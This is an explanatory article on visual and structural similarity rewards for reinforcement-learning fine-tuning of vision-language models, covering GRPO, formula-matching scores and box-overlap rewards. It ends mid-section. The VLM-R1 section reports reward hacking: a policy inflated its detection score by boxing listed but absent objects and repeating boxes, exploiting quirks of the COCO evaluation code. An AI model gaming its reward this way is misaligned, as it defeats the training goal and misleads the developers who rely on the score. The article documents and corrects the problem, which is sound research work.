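# Visual and structural similarity rewards for fine-tuning vision-language models

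## How a reward steers fine-tuning, and what accuracy and format rewards check

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. That text can be a plain answer to a question, the corner coordinates of a box around an object, a table in HTML, or a program in a drawing language such as SVG, which web browsers turn into pictures. Boxes, tables and drawings have a shape or structure that two quite different strings can both describe. Visual and structural similarity rewards are training scores that measure how close the described box, table or drawing is to a reference (an image, an annotation or a piece of code), whether or not the strings match. Researchers use these rewards during fine-tuning, the stage of training that adapts an already capable model to a task.

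### Imitation and reward

Fine-tuning usually starts with imitation. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model receives an input $x$ together with a reference output $y^*$ and learns to reproduce it token by token, a token being a word fragment, number or symbol. Training lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_l \mid x, y^*_{<l}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, seen as a probability distribution over outputs, and $y^*_{<l}$ stands for the reference tokens before position $l$. This is cheap, because one pass trains on every prefix of the reference at once. But nothing in the sum depends on what the finished code draws. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, suspect that this is why SFT models for SVG loop or hallucinate on complex images. The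 loss can also punish good work: as Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Intermediate Renders for Image-to-Code Generation*, point out, a program that draws the right picture in different code from the reference may still incur a penalty.

In reinforcement learning, the model (the *policy*) writes its own complete output $o$ (a *rollout*) instead of learning to copy a reference output. A function $R$ assigns the rollout a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to increase the expected reward.

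It is not obvious that this can work when $R$ involves drawing a picture. Neural networks learn by gradients, so one would expect to need a derivative of the score with respect to every parameter, but two steps prevent gradients from passing through. Picking a token is a discrete choice, which has no derivative, and rendering (running the code to produce the image) happens in an outside program. Differentiable renderers such as DiffVG pass gradients from pixels back to the coordinates of a set of curves. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that this is not enough, because the discrete choice of tokens still lies between those coordinates and the model's parameters.

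Reinforcement learning gets around both obstacles with an old identity, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, take as their starting point:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}[R(o)] = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(R(o) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\big].$$

To derive it, we write the expected reward as a sum over all possible outputs, $\sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid x) R(o)$, and differentiate. The reward for a fixed output is constant, so we differentiate only the probability, and the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$ turns the result back into an expectation. The baseline $b$ can be any number that does not depend on the rollout. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the probabilities always sum to one, and a well-chosen $b$ makes the estimate less noisy. We only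 need the derivative of the log-probability of the tokens the policy generated, which we can compute from the network, so $R$ can use a renderer, a table parser or a second model as long as it returns a number.

A model that never samples a correct answer gets no signal from the reward, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. This is one reason to run SFT before reinforcement learning. That order is common for vision-to-code, the task of writing code that reproduces an input image when rendered.

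For general visual questions, *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe for VLMs, compared SFT and reinforcement learning on the same 600,000 examples. The 7-billion-parameter starting model averaged 52.4 over 30 benchmarks. SFT raised the average to 52.8 and reinforcement learning raised it to 57.2. The gap probably overstates the advantage of reinforcement learning somewhat, because the SFT model learned to answer directly while the reinforcement learning model wrote out its reasoning first.

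### Group Relative Policy Optimization, step by step

Most work on visual rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in text. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline. GRPO doesn't need that network because it uses the average score of several rollouts for the same input as the baseline.

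For each input $x$, the training program samples a group of $G$ rollouts $o_1, \dots, o_G$ from the current policy, of which it keeps a frozen copy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. DeepSeek used 64 rollouts per question in 2024 and 16 a year later. The reward function scores each rollout, giving $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The program then computes the *advantage* of each rollout, which says how much better it did than its group:

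$$A_i = (r_i - \bar r)\,/\,\sigma.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average of the group's $G$ scores, and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, the square root of the average squared difference from $\bar r$.

Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, so when a program draws nine shapes well and misplaces one, the code for the misplaced shape gets the same advantage as the code for the other nine.

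The update itself works on the ratio $\rho_i = \pi_\theta(o_i \mid x) / \pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid x)$, which starts at 1 and moves as training changes the parameters. GRPO maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can push the policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a rollout with a positive advantage stops contributing once the policy has made it 20 percent more likely than before, and a rollout with a negative advantage stops once it has become 20 percent less likely. (The original paper computes the ratio for each token and averages over the rollout's length. The formula above treats the rollout as a unit.)

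The last term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy has drifted from a fixed earlier version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after SFT. DeepSeek estimates the drift as $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - \log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta) - 1$, which is zero where the two models agree and positive where they differ. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight $\beta$ to 0.04 in the 2024 paper.

Many text-only systems now set $\beta$ to zero. Liu et al. argue that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where a *learned* reward model is accurate, and that a fixed rule for checking answers isn't limited to such a region. This argument is weaker when the reward includes a pretrained image encoder or a judge model, because those are learned too. Rodriguez et al. and Kaduri et al. both score rendered images and include the penalty in their objectives.

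Dividing by $\sigma$ is also optional, and people disagree about it. Rodriguez and colleagues only subtract the mean. So do Liu and colleagues, who consider the division a bias because $\sigma$ is small when almost all rollouts succeed or almost all fail, and dividing by it inflates the weight of that question. Under Bay and Yearick's formulas for right-or-wrong rewards, a group with one success in eight moves the policy about 66 percent as strongly as an evenly split group if the algorithm divides by $\sigma$, and about 44 percent as strongly if it does not.

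Experimental results are mixed on whether the division helps. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) reports 58.3 percent accuracy with the division and 54.1 percent without it on a set of moderately easy competition problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three random seeds. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that the division generally lowered final performance on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Both used text-only tasks, so they provide little evidence about graded visual scores. The choice matters more when a reward has several terms, and the later discussion of how to combine them covers this.

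### Accuracy and format rewards

The 2024 version of GRPO took its scores from a learned reward model. What spread through the field was the simpler scheme DeepSeek described a year later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where fixed rules do the scoring:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}}.$$

The accuracy reward checks whether the final answer is right. For mathematics, the model must put its answer in a marked box so a program can compare it with the reference answer. For programming problems, a compiler runs the code against test cases. The format reward checks only that the reasoning is between designated tags, not what it contains. DeepSeek gave the two rewards equal weight.

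VLM researchers carried this over almost unchanged. In *HopChain* (2026), the input includes an image, and the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For image classification, *Visual-RFT* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for the right class and 0 for a wrong one, plus a format term. Predicted boxes almost never match reference boxes exactly, so for object detection *Visual-RFT* uses the average intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, plus a confidence term and the format term. Numerical estimates can also get partial credit. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), a model estimates how far a robot has got with a task, and its accuracy reward is $\alpha \exp(-|\hat p - p|/\tau)$, which decays smoothly as the estimate $\hat p$ moves away from the true progress $p$.

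In 2026 the group comparison is standard, but most other details vary. *Vero*, a fair sample of current practice, uses a reward of 0.8 times accuracy plus 0.2 times format, with a deduction for responses that approach the length limit. It has no KL penalty, sets a looser clipping bound above than below, and computes the probability ratio over the whole response. *Visual-RFT++* (2026) keeps the direct verification and normalised group scores of *Visual-RFT*. Some teams have dropped the format term. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a text-only recipe, rewards only correctness, on the grounds that format rewards can hinder exploration.

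In *Vero*, Sarch and colleagues check accuracy by routing each example to one of ten functions, including exact string match, numeric comparison, box overlap and a language model that grades open-ended replies. They compared this with a single widely used checker for mathematical answers. On charts, science problems and spatial questions, the single checker scored within a point of the ten functions. It scored four points lower on tasks that involve locating and counting objects. On captioning and instruction following it scored 34.3, compared with 70.6 for the ten functions and 64.8 for the untrained model. The plain accuracy reward therefore loses almost nothing when the answer is a number or a letter. The choice of training algorithm made little difference in a shorter test on five of the six categories, where GRPO and two of its variants finished within 0.4 points of one another.

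All of these scores are *proxy rewards*, measurable substitutes for the quality that training is meant to improve. A matching answer is used as evidence that the model read the image correctly, but Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Vision-SR1* that a VLM can also reach it from background knowledge, with little use of the image. DeepSeek preferred rules to neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found the neural models vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure.

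### A group in which every rollout fails

Suppose the input is a picture of an icon, the task is to write SVG that reproduces it, and the accuracy reward is 1 only if the code matches the reference code exactly. The policy writes four programs. One draws the icon almost perfectly, two are recognisable, and one is a mess. None matches the reference string, so all four score 0. The mean is 0, every difference from the mean is 0, and the policy learns nothing from the group, not even that the first program beat the last. (The standard deviation is 0 as well. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by it.)

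If the same four programs are scored by how closely their pictures resemble the target, they might get 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The mean is 0.55. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.25. Dividing by four gives a variance of 0.0625, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.25.

| Program | Exact match | Advantage | Graded score | Minus the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
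| Mess | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | -0.35 | -1.4 |
| Recognisable | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | -0.05 | -0.2 |
| Recognisable, slightly better | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Nearly perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 1.4 |

Unanimous groups are common in practice. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, all $G$ rollouts agree with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With a 5 percent success rate and eight rollouts, that probability is 66 percent. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44 percent of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of some 215,000 mathematics problems. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes how these groups also shrink the batch's gradient and make it more sensitive to noise. *DAPO* (2025), one of the GRPO variants in the *Vero* comparison, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer and samples more prompts to fill the batch. This restores the batch but discards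 the hard inputs, while a graded score lets training make some use of them.

Graded scores almost never tie, so small differences between rollouts can produce large advantages. Four rollouts scoring 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 receive advantages of about -1.3, -0.4, 0.4 and 1.3 after division by the group's standard deviation. The extremes are nearly as large as those in the table, even if a difference of 0.01 is only noise in the measure. Training therefore depends heavily on whether the score orders rollouts correctly when their scores are close.

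Four kinds of reward give graded scores without comparing text. Overlap rewards measure how much a predicted region, such as a box or a mask, overlaps the reference region. Rendered-image rewards run the model's code and compare the resulting image with the target, either pixel by pixel or by features from a pretrained image encoder. Parsed-structure rewards split the output and the reference into pieces, such as table cells or chart elements, and measure how well the pieces match. Judge-model rewards use another model to compare the output with the reference and return a score or a list of errors.

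## What text matching and format checks miss

Overlap, rendering, parsing and judge-model rewards all take more work to build than a string comparison. Whether a task needs one depends mostly on how the text of an answer relates to what it describes. A string comparison is enough for a multiple-choice question, because the letter B is itself the answer. But the text for a chart or formula is a set of drawing instructions, and comparing the instructions can give a very different result from comparing the drawings.

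### A bar chart in 19 characters

Suppose the reference is this line of Python, which uses the plotting library Matplotlib to draw bars of height 3, 5 and 2:

`plt.bar(x, [3,5,2])`

A common way to grade text is *edit similarity*,

$$s(y, y^*) = 1 - \frac{d(y, y^*)}{\max(|y|, |y^*|)},$$

where the edit distance $d$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output $y$ into the reference $y^*$. *Infinity Parser* (2025), a VLM that transcribes scanned documents, uses a normalised edit distance like this as one of its training rewards.

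One rollout writes 9 instead of 5. Another draws the correct bars with a different library, Seaborn, and its code differs from the reference by three substitutions and eight insertions.

| Output | Edits | Edit similarity | Exact match | Bar heights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `plt.bar(x, [3,9,2])` | 1 of 19 | 0.95 | 0 | one bar 80% too tall |
| `sns.barplot(x=x, y=[3,5,2])` | 11 of 27 | 0.59 | 0 | all correct |

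If these two rollouts make up a group, the wrong chart gets an advantage of +1 and the correct chart gets -1. Training on edit similarity would then push the policy towards the wrong chart. With exact match, both rollouts would score 0 and the group would have no effect.

Text matching fails in two separate ways in this example. Many programs draw the same chart, so a program with a low text score can still produce a good picture. *Who Leads Now?* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls chart-to-code generation "inherently one-to-many" for this reason. Characters in a program also differ enormously in how much they affect the picture, so the picture can be bad even when the text score is high.

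### The evidence from formula recognition

Researchers have studied both faults most closely in formula recognition, where a model converts an image of a formula into LaTeX. *Image Over Text* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of $(x+y)+z=x+(y+z)$. The reference code uses `\left` and `\right`, which size brackets to fit their contents, while the model writes plain brackets. The two formulas look identical, but exact match gives 0 and the normalised edit distance is 0.571 instead of 0. BLEU, a translation measure that counts short runs of shared tokens, gives 0.449 instead of 1. Another prediction in the paper misreads a z as a 2 but gets better BLEU and edit-distance scores than this correct one.

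Rewriting both strings in a standard notation before comparing them removes some of these differences, such as the order of subscripts and superscripts, but not all, because LaTeX and its packages have too many synonyms to list.

The paper's alternative, Character Detection Matching (CDM), compares the rendered formulas symbol by symbol. It splits both LaTeX strings into tokens and renders each token in its own colour, so that a program can locate each symbol's box. It then pairs the symbols using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total penalty. A pair's penalty is higher if the symbols differ, their boxes are far apart, or they appear at different points in the source code. The penalty for tokens that differ in code but look the same is only 0.05, compared with 1 for a real mismatch.

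The cheapest assignment can still contain bad pairs. For $2^3$ and $3^2$ it might match the 2 with the 2 and the 3 with the 3. CDM therefore discards pairs whose symbols differ, and pairs whose positions do not fit a common shift and change of scale. The final score is

$$\text{CDM} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the surviving pairs, $FP$ the unmatched symbols in the prediction and $FN$ the unmatched symbols in the reference. If both formulas have ten symbols and nine pairs survive, the score is 18/20, or 0.9. Code that fails to render scores 0.

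To test whether notation affects the score, the team had GPT-4 rewrite 50 formulas five times each and checked by hand that all 250 versions rendered identically. Every version scored 1 under CDM, but the BLEU scores varied. Annotators then compared the two scores on 1,008 predictions without knowing which was which. They preferred CDM in 64 percent of cases and BLEU in 3 percent, and found both credible in 32 percent.

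The choice of score also changes how good a model appears. On a test set of 23,757 formulas, 48 percent of the outputs from the recogniser UniMERNet matched the reference string, but 81 percent had a perfect CDM score. On one subset, the commercial tool Mathpix scored higher than UniMERNet on BLEU but lower on CDM. Annotators had produced that subset's references by correcting Mathpix output, so *Image Over Text* attributes Mathpix's higher BLEU score to its writing style. A text reward would presumably train a policy to copy such a style along with the mathematics.

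### How well CDM has held up

In *PA-CDM*, Luo (2026) reimplemented CDM and reproduced the official scores exactly on 985 handwritten formulas. In a human study of 990 formula pairs, CDM matched human scores no better than edit similarity did, with rank correlations of 0.947 and 0.949 respectively. By contrast, Horn and Keuper (2025), in *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs*, found correlations on 250 pairs of about 0 for text similarity, 0.34 for CDM and up to 0.78 for language models acting as judges.

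The choice of samples probably explains much of this disagreement. About half of Luo's pairs were perfect under his own stricter variant of CDM, and almost any measure can separate perfect formulas from bad ones. Horn and Keuper removed pairs that both CDM and the judge had scored as perfect, which leaves the hard cases and tends to lower the correlations. Their human raters also disagreed on some of these cases, giving one pair 1, 3 and 9 out of 10.

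CDM also misses some structural errors. When Luo swapped the numerator and denominator of a fraction, the average CDM score was still 0.86. His variant, which records each symbol's role in the formula as well as its position, gave 0.63.

Some developers already use CDM as a training reward. *TeleOCR* (2026) uses it as the GRPO reward for formulas, and *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) makes it the formula part of a reward for whole pages. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026) uses edit similarity on normalised LaTeX instead, because CDM would need a TeX renderer inside the program that computes rewards. In its smaller model, the average formula reward fell from 0.872 in the first 100 training steps to 0.849 in steps 401 to 500. The run mixed many tasks, so it is hard to attribute the drop to the choice of reward. Luo is comparing CDM, his variant and a third image-based score as GRPO rewards, but has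 not yet reported results.

The most useful training evidence comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DocPO*, who trained a 3-billion-parameter VLM to transcribe text, tables and formulas. They compared edit distance with rewards designed for each element. These are the results on their own set of difficult examples:

| Element | Before reinforcement learning | Edit-distance reward | Element-specific reward |
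|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text (error, lower is better) | 0.091 | 0.033 | not applicable |
| Tables (score, higher is better) | 83.2 | 86.0 | 87.2 |
| Formulas (score, higher is better) | 86.7 | 85.9 | 87.7 |

Edit distance worked very well as a reward on plain text, where there is essentially one right string. It helped with tables, though less than a reward that compares them as trees of rows and cells. On formulas, it made the model slightly worse on this set and only slightly better on a standard benchmark (92.6 to 92.9). The formula-specific reward goes beyond text matching without using an image. It gives 0 to code that doesn't compile. Otherwise, it combines a language model's yes-or-no judgment of whether the two formulas mean the same thing, weighted 0.8, with edit similarity, weighted 0.2.

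### Near misses and format checks

An exact-match reward does not rank a wrong chart above a right one, but it treats all wrong charts alike. Even when one rollout in a group of eight succeeds and gets an advantage of about 2.65, the other seven each get -0.38, whether they produced a chart with one slightly misplaced label or a blank page.

Several studies have replaced binary rewards with graded ones when training VLMs to evaluate images. *REVEALER* (2025) trained a model to judge whether the elements of a prompt appear in a generated picture. It reports 79.6 percent accuracy with graded rewards and 77.5 percent with binary ones, and training was steadier with graded rewards. *VisualQuality-R1* (2025) found that a graded reward generalised better for rating image quality. In *T2I-Eval-R1* (2025), switching to a binary reward clearly hurt performance when the model had to give a score on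 a scale. It hurt less when the model chose between three verdicts on a pair of images, as one would expect, since three options leave less room for a near miss.

Graded rewards don't always work better than thresholded ones. In *Dr. Seg*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to locate objects from descriptions and replaced thresholded scores with raw continuous ones. Results improved by 1.0 to 1.5 points on three simpler benchmarks but fell from 65.5 to 64.7 on a harder one that mixes single and multiple objects. They attribute the drop to summing several graded scores, which lets the score that varies most dominate the update.

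Format rewards run out of variation sooner. Suppose every rollout in a group follows the template and earns 1 point for it, so its total is $r_i = a_i + 1$, where $a_i$ is its accuracy score. The group's mean is then $\bar a + 1$, and

$$r_i - \bar r = (a_i + 1) - (\bar a + 1) = a_i - \bar a.$$

The format point cancels out and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the policy gets the same update as it would without the format reward.

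*SDR* (2026) trained VLMs to write radiology reports with different rewards and compared the results using BLEU. For one model, the single-word overlap score was 0.345 after SFT, 0.348 after training on a format reward alone, 0.352 with exact match and 0.379 with a graded reward based on the distance between two sets. The format result is consistent with SFT having already taught the template. On three-word sequences, however, the same model scored lower with the graded reward (0.191) than after SFT (0.198).

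A format check is still useful after every rollout passes it, because if the policy starts to drift from the template, the failing rollouts immediately get lower rewards than the rest.

### Where exact matching is the better choice

Exact matching has most of the properties one wants in a reward for arithmetic, multiple choice and other questions with one short answer. It takes almost no compute, it is easy to see why a rollout scored 0, and the same rollout always gets the same score. By comparison, the judge model in Luo's study used about 2,300 tokens per score and sometimes gave different scores to the same rollout.

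Exact matching is also hard to game, because the policy has to produce the right answer to get the reward. It can still guess, and a random guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time, but it gains nothing from an answer that merely resembles the correct one. Edit similarity would reward such answers. If the correct answer is 1024, an answer of 9024 would earn 0.75 because three of its four digits match, even though it is off by 8,000.

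VLM developers still use right-or-wrong rewards for such questions, as in *Vision-G1* (2025). *World2VLM* (2026) uses a binary reward for yes-or-no questions and a geometric one for boxes. *Look Before You Reason* (2026) keeps answer correctness as the main signal and adds a small reward for looking in the right place. The added reward can raise the score of a partly correct rollout, but it cannot raise a correct one above 1.

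Pass-or-fail scoring can also work for outputs with many valid forms, if the tests check only what those forms share. Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025), in *olmOCR 2*, score a transcribed page with small tests, such as whether a phrase appears, whether one cell is to the left of another, or whether a formula renders with its symbols in the right relative positions. The reading-order test accepts a figure caption before or after the paragraph beside it, while edit distance heavily penalises one of these placements. The page's reward is the fraction of tests it passes. Their overall benchmark score rose from 78.5 to 82.4 and the table score from 72.9 to 84.9, although new training data and averaging six models also contributed.

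Someone still has to decide what counts as the same. Horn and Keuper consider identical rendering too strict for formulas, since $a/b$ and $\frac{a}{b}$ look different but mean the same thing. That objection matters much less if the goal is to reproduce the page than if it is to extract mathematics from a paper.

### Choosing a reward for a task

1. **Is there one right string?** Ignore harmless differences such as spaces and capital letters. If the answer is short, use exact matching, with a format check if a program needs help finding the answer. If it is a long passage of plain text, edit similarity is a reasonable choice.
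2. **If many strings are right, can a program render or parse the output?** If so, compare the picture or the parts. Try the comparison on a few equivalent rewrites and a few small but serious errors first, because looking at the picture is no guarantee. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Visual-to-Code Generation via Symbolic Rewards and Reference-Guided Code Optimization*, show CLIP, a pretrained image encoder, giving similarities of 0.91 and 0.94 to outputs with wrong axis labels or wrong prices. If no program can render or parse the output, a judge model is the main remaining option.
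3. **Does partial success have value?** A chart with nine correct bars out of ten is worth more than a blank one, so a graded score makes sense. If one error makes the output useless, a pass-or-fail test on the rendered or parsed result is closer to the real goal. Partial credit may still be worth adding early in training, when hardly any rollout passes.

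## Rewards from overlap between boxes, points, masks and solids

When a VLM locates an object in a picture, it outputs a string of numbers such as `[120, 40, 220, 140]`, which give the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box in pixels. Two such strings almost never match exactly, but each describes a region, and a short program can measure how much the two regions overlap.

### Intersection over union

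For a predicted region $B$ and a reference region $B^*$, the formula is

$$\text{IoU}(B, B^*) = \frac{|B \cap B^*|}{|B \cup B^*|},$$

where the bars stand for area. Identical regions score 1 and regions that share nothing score 0. Suppose the reference is a box of 100 by 100 pixels, and the prediction has the right size but sits 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.67.

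| Box size | Sideways shift | Shared area | Area covered together | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 20 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 0.67 |
| 100 × 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 0.33 |
| 100 × 100 | 100 | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 100 × 100 | 300 | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 20 × 20 | 20 | 0 | 800 | 0 |

If $s$ is the shift as a fraction of the box's width, IoU is $(1-s)/(1+s)$ until $s$ reaches 1, and 0 after that. So IoU depends on the size of the error relative to the object. A 20-pixel error lowers IoU by a third on a box 100 pixels wide, and reduces it to 0 on a box 20 pixels wide or narrower. This is reasonable as a measure of quality, but a policy gets far fewer non-zero rewards to learn from when the objects are small.

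IoU is also 0 whenever the boxes don't overlap, whether the prediction is 100 pixels off or 300, so it gives a graded reward only to a policy that can already roughly locate the object. If every rollout in a group misses, the policy learns no more from IoU than it would from exact matching.

When there is only one object to find, IoU can serve directly as the accuracy reward. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used IoU plus a format reward to train a 3-billion-parameter VLM to find the object that a phrase describes. On a validation set similar to the training data, accuracy rose from 88.7 to 90.6 with these rewards, while SFT left it at 88.7. On descriptions that need some reasoning, such as working out which player is the goalkeeper, accuracy rose from 56.5 to 63.1, while SFT lowered it to 54.8.

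*EGM* (2026) combines IoU with a term for whether the model found the right object. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) lets the model revise its box several times. Its first reward had six components and 15 adjustable parameters, and training was unstable because the components partly cancelled each other. Training became stable when this reward was replaced with the IoU of the last box plus 0.1 times the fraction of boxes that a program could parse.

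### Several boxes at once

In object detection, the policy has to find every instance of a category, so a program must decide which predicted box belongs to which reference box before it can compute IoU. *Visual-RFT* asks the policy for a confidence with each box, sorts the boxes by confidence and matches them to reference boxes. It sets a box's IoU to 0 if it has no match or its overlap is below a threshold.

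Matching boxes in order of confidence is fast but can leave a good box unmatched. Suppose the most confident box overlaps dog A by 0.60 and dog B by 0.55, and the next box overlaps dog A by 0.70 and dog B not at all. If the first box is matched to dog A, the second has no match and the total overlap is 0.60. The Hungarian algorithm, which CDM uses for formula symbols, would match the first box to dog B and the second to dog A, for a total of 1.25.

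After matching, the IoUs have to become one number. The choice of what to divide by decides whether the reward measures precision (the share of predicted boxes that are right) or recall (the share of reference boxes that the policy found). Here are three rollouts for a picture of two dogs, with overlaps of 0.8 and 0.6:

| Rollout | Sum of IoUs | Divided by predicted boxes | Divided by reference boxes | Twice the sum, divided by all boxes |
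|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, on the first dog | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Both dogs | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Both dogs and a duplicate | 1.4 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Dividing by the number of predicted boxes favours the rollout that leaves out a dog, and using the number of reference boxes instead does not penalise duplicates. Only the reward in the last column gives its highest score to the complete answer without duplicates.

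*Visual-RFT* divides by the $n$ predicted boxes. Its reward is

$$R_d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{iou}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i + R_{\text{format}},$$

where $r_i$ is the stated confidence $c_i$ if box $i$ has a match and $1 - c_i$ if it doesn't. The middle term teaches the policy to be confident about good boxes and doubtful about bad ones. Neither average contains a penalty for an object the policy leaves out, so one perfect, confident box in a crowded picture earns the maximum.

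This incentive doesn't seem to have dominated in practice. *Visual-RFT* evaluates its models with mean average precision (mAP), which falls when a model misses objects. Average precision is computed by going down the list of boxes from most to least confident and averaging the precision at each level of recall. mAP then averages over categories and, in the version used with the COCO image collection, over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. These are the results for a 2-billion-parameter VLM on eight COCO categories after 200 training steps. The untrained model scored 19.6 mAP.

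| Training images per category | mAP after SFT | mAP after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 41.5 |
| 4 | 25.2 | 40.6 |
| 8 | 30.2 | 47.4 |
| 16 | 31.3 | 46.8 |

The largest of these training sets has 128 images. The advantage over SFT is 14 to 21 points here and shrinks to 10 points for a 7-billion-parameter model with four images per category (54.3 against 44.1). (The gains that the paper advertises are mostly over the untrained model, which makes them look larger than the gains over SFT.)

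The policy also improved on categories it had never trained on. Reinforcement learning with 6,000 annotations from 65 COCO categories raised the small model's mAP on 15 other categories from 9.8 to 31.3, while SFT reached only 13.6. *Visual-RFT++* repeated this test with a different split and ten images from each of 48 categories. Reinforcement learning again scored higher than SFT, but by a smaller margin (27.9 to 16.7).

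These gains can't all be credited to the overlap reward. *Visual-RFT* also used a plain right-or-wrong reward to teach the same model to tell apart similar flowers, pets, aircraft and cars from one example each. The margin over SFT was even wider on that task, 80.3 percent to 51.7. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks*, also found reinforcement learning generally better than SFT across visual tasks. The detection results therefore show that IoU works as a reward, but not how much of the gain depended on it.

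### The surplus boxes in VLM-R1

One way to balance precision and recall is to use the benchmark's own metric as the reward. Shen and colleagues tried this for detection, scoring each rollout by its mAP on a single image. After training, the model's mAP on the benchmark fell from 14.2 to 11.8.

The cause was a detail of the official COCO evaluation code, which skips any category that has no reference box. This rarely matters over a whole dataset, where nearly every category occurs somewhere, but it matters a great deal on a single image. Shen and colleagues' prompts listed the objects to look for, including one to three that were not in the picture, and the code ignored any boxes the policy drew for these. The policy could therefore raise its reward by drawing boxes for everything on the list, with no penalty for the absent objects.

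Shen and colleagues also describe reward hacking in which the policy repeated the same boxes, some correct and some wrong, and still got high rewards. This was possible because false boxes after the last correct one do not change average precision. Rollouts became much longer during training, especially without a KL penalty.

Their fix, *odLength*, multiplies the metric by a penalty for surplus boxes:

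$$R = \min\left(1, \frac{L_{\text{gt}}}{L_{\text{pred}}}\right) \cdot \text{mAP},$$

where $L_{\text{gt}}$ is the number of reference boxes and $L_{\text{pred}}$ the number of predicted boxes. If a picture contains two objects and the policy lists ten boxes, the factor is 0.2, and even a perfect mAP earns only 0.2.

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | COCO mAP | Precision | Recall | OVDEval |
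|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| SFT | 18.5 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 26.5 |
| Reward: average precision at IoU 0.5 | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 | 21.5 |
| Reward: mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| Reward: odLength | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

(The COCO set here leaves out categories with more than ten boxes. OVDEval is a harder detection benchmark with descriptions that involve positions, relationships and negation. The paper's prose gives the last model's precision as 57.6, but four of its tables have 67.3.)

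Penalizing surplus boxes raised precision by 21 points and recall by 10 over the plain mAP reward, although such a penalty might be expected to reduce recall. Shen and colleagues observed that the policy had begun to reason about which objects were present before it drew any boxes. For larger models, the gain was mostly in precision. At 32 billion parameters, precision rose from 57.3 to 74.0 but recall only from 47.6 to 48.7, which they attribute to the penalty making the model more cautious.

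odLength compares counts and nothing else. If the picture contains two dogs and the policy boxes one dog and an absent cat, the factor is still 1 and the cat still costs nothing. A direct repair would be to count boxes for absent categories as errors when computing the metric.

Improving the reward was not enough, because the training data also mattered. The successful run used D³, a dataset whose queries are full descriptions. Training on COCO, which has one-word labels, reduced COCO mAP to 12.6. Small objects also remained difficult. On OVDEval's colour questions, which involve many small objects, the model improved only from 2.9 to 4.5, while OmDet, a specialised detector, scored 22.9. The reward may explain this, since it is nearly always 0 for small boxes, but the VLM's image encoder could equally be the cause.

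### Points on a screen

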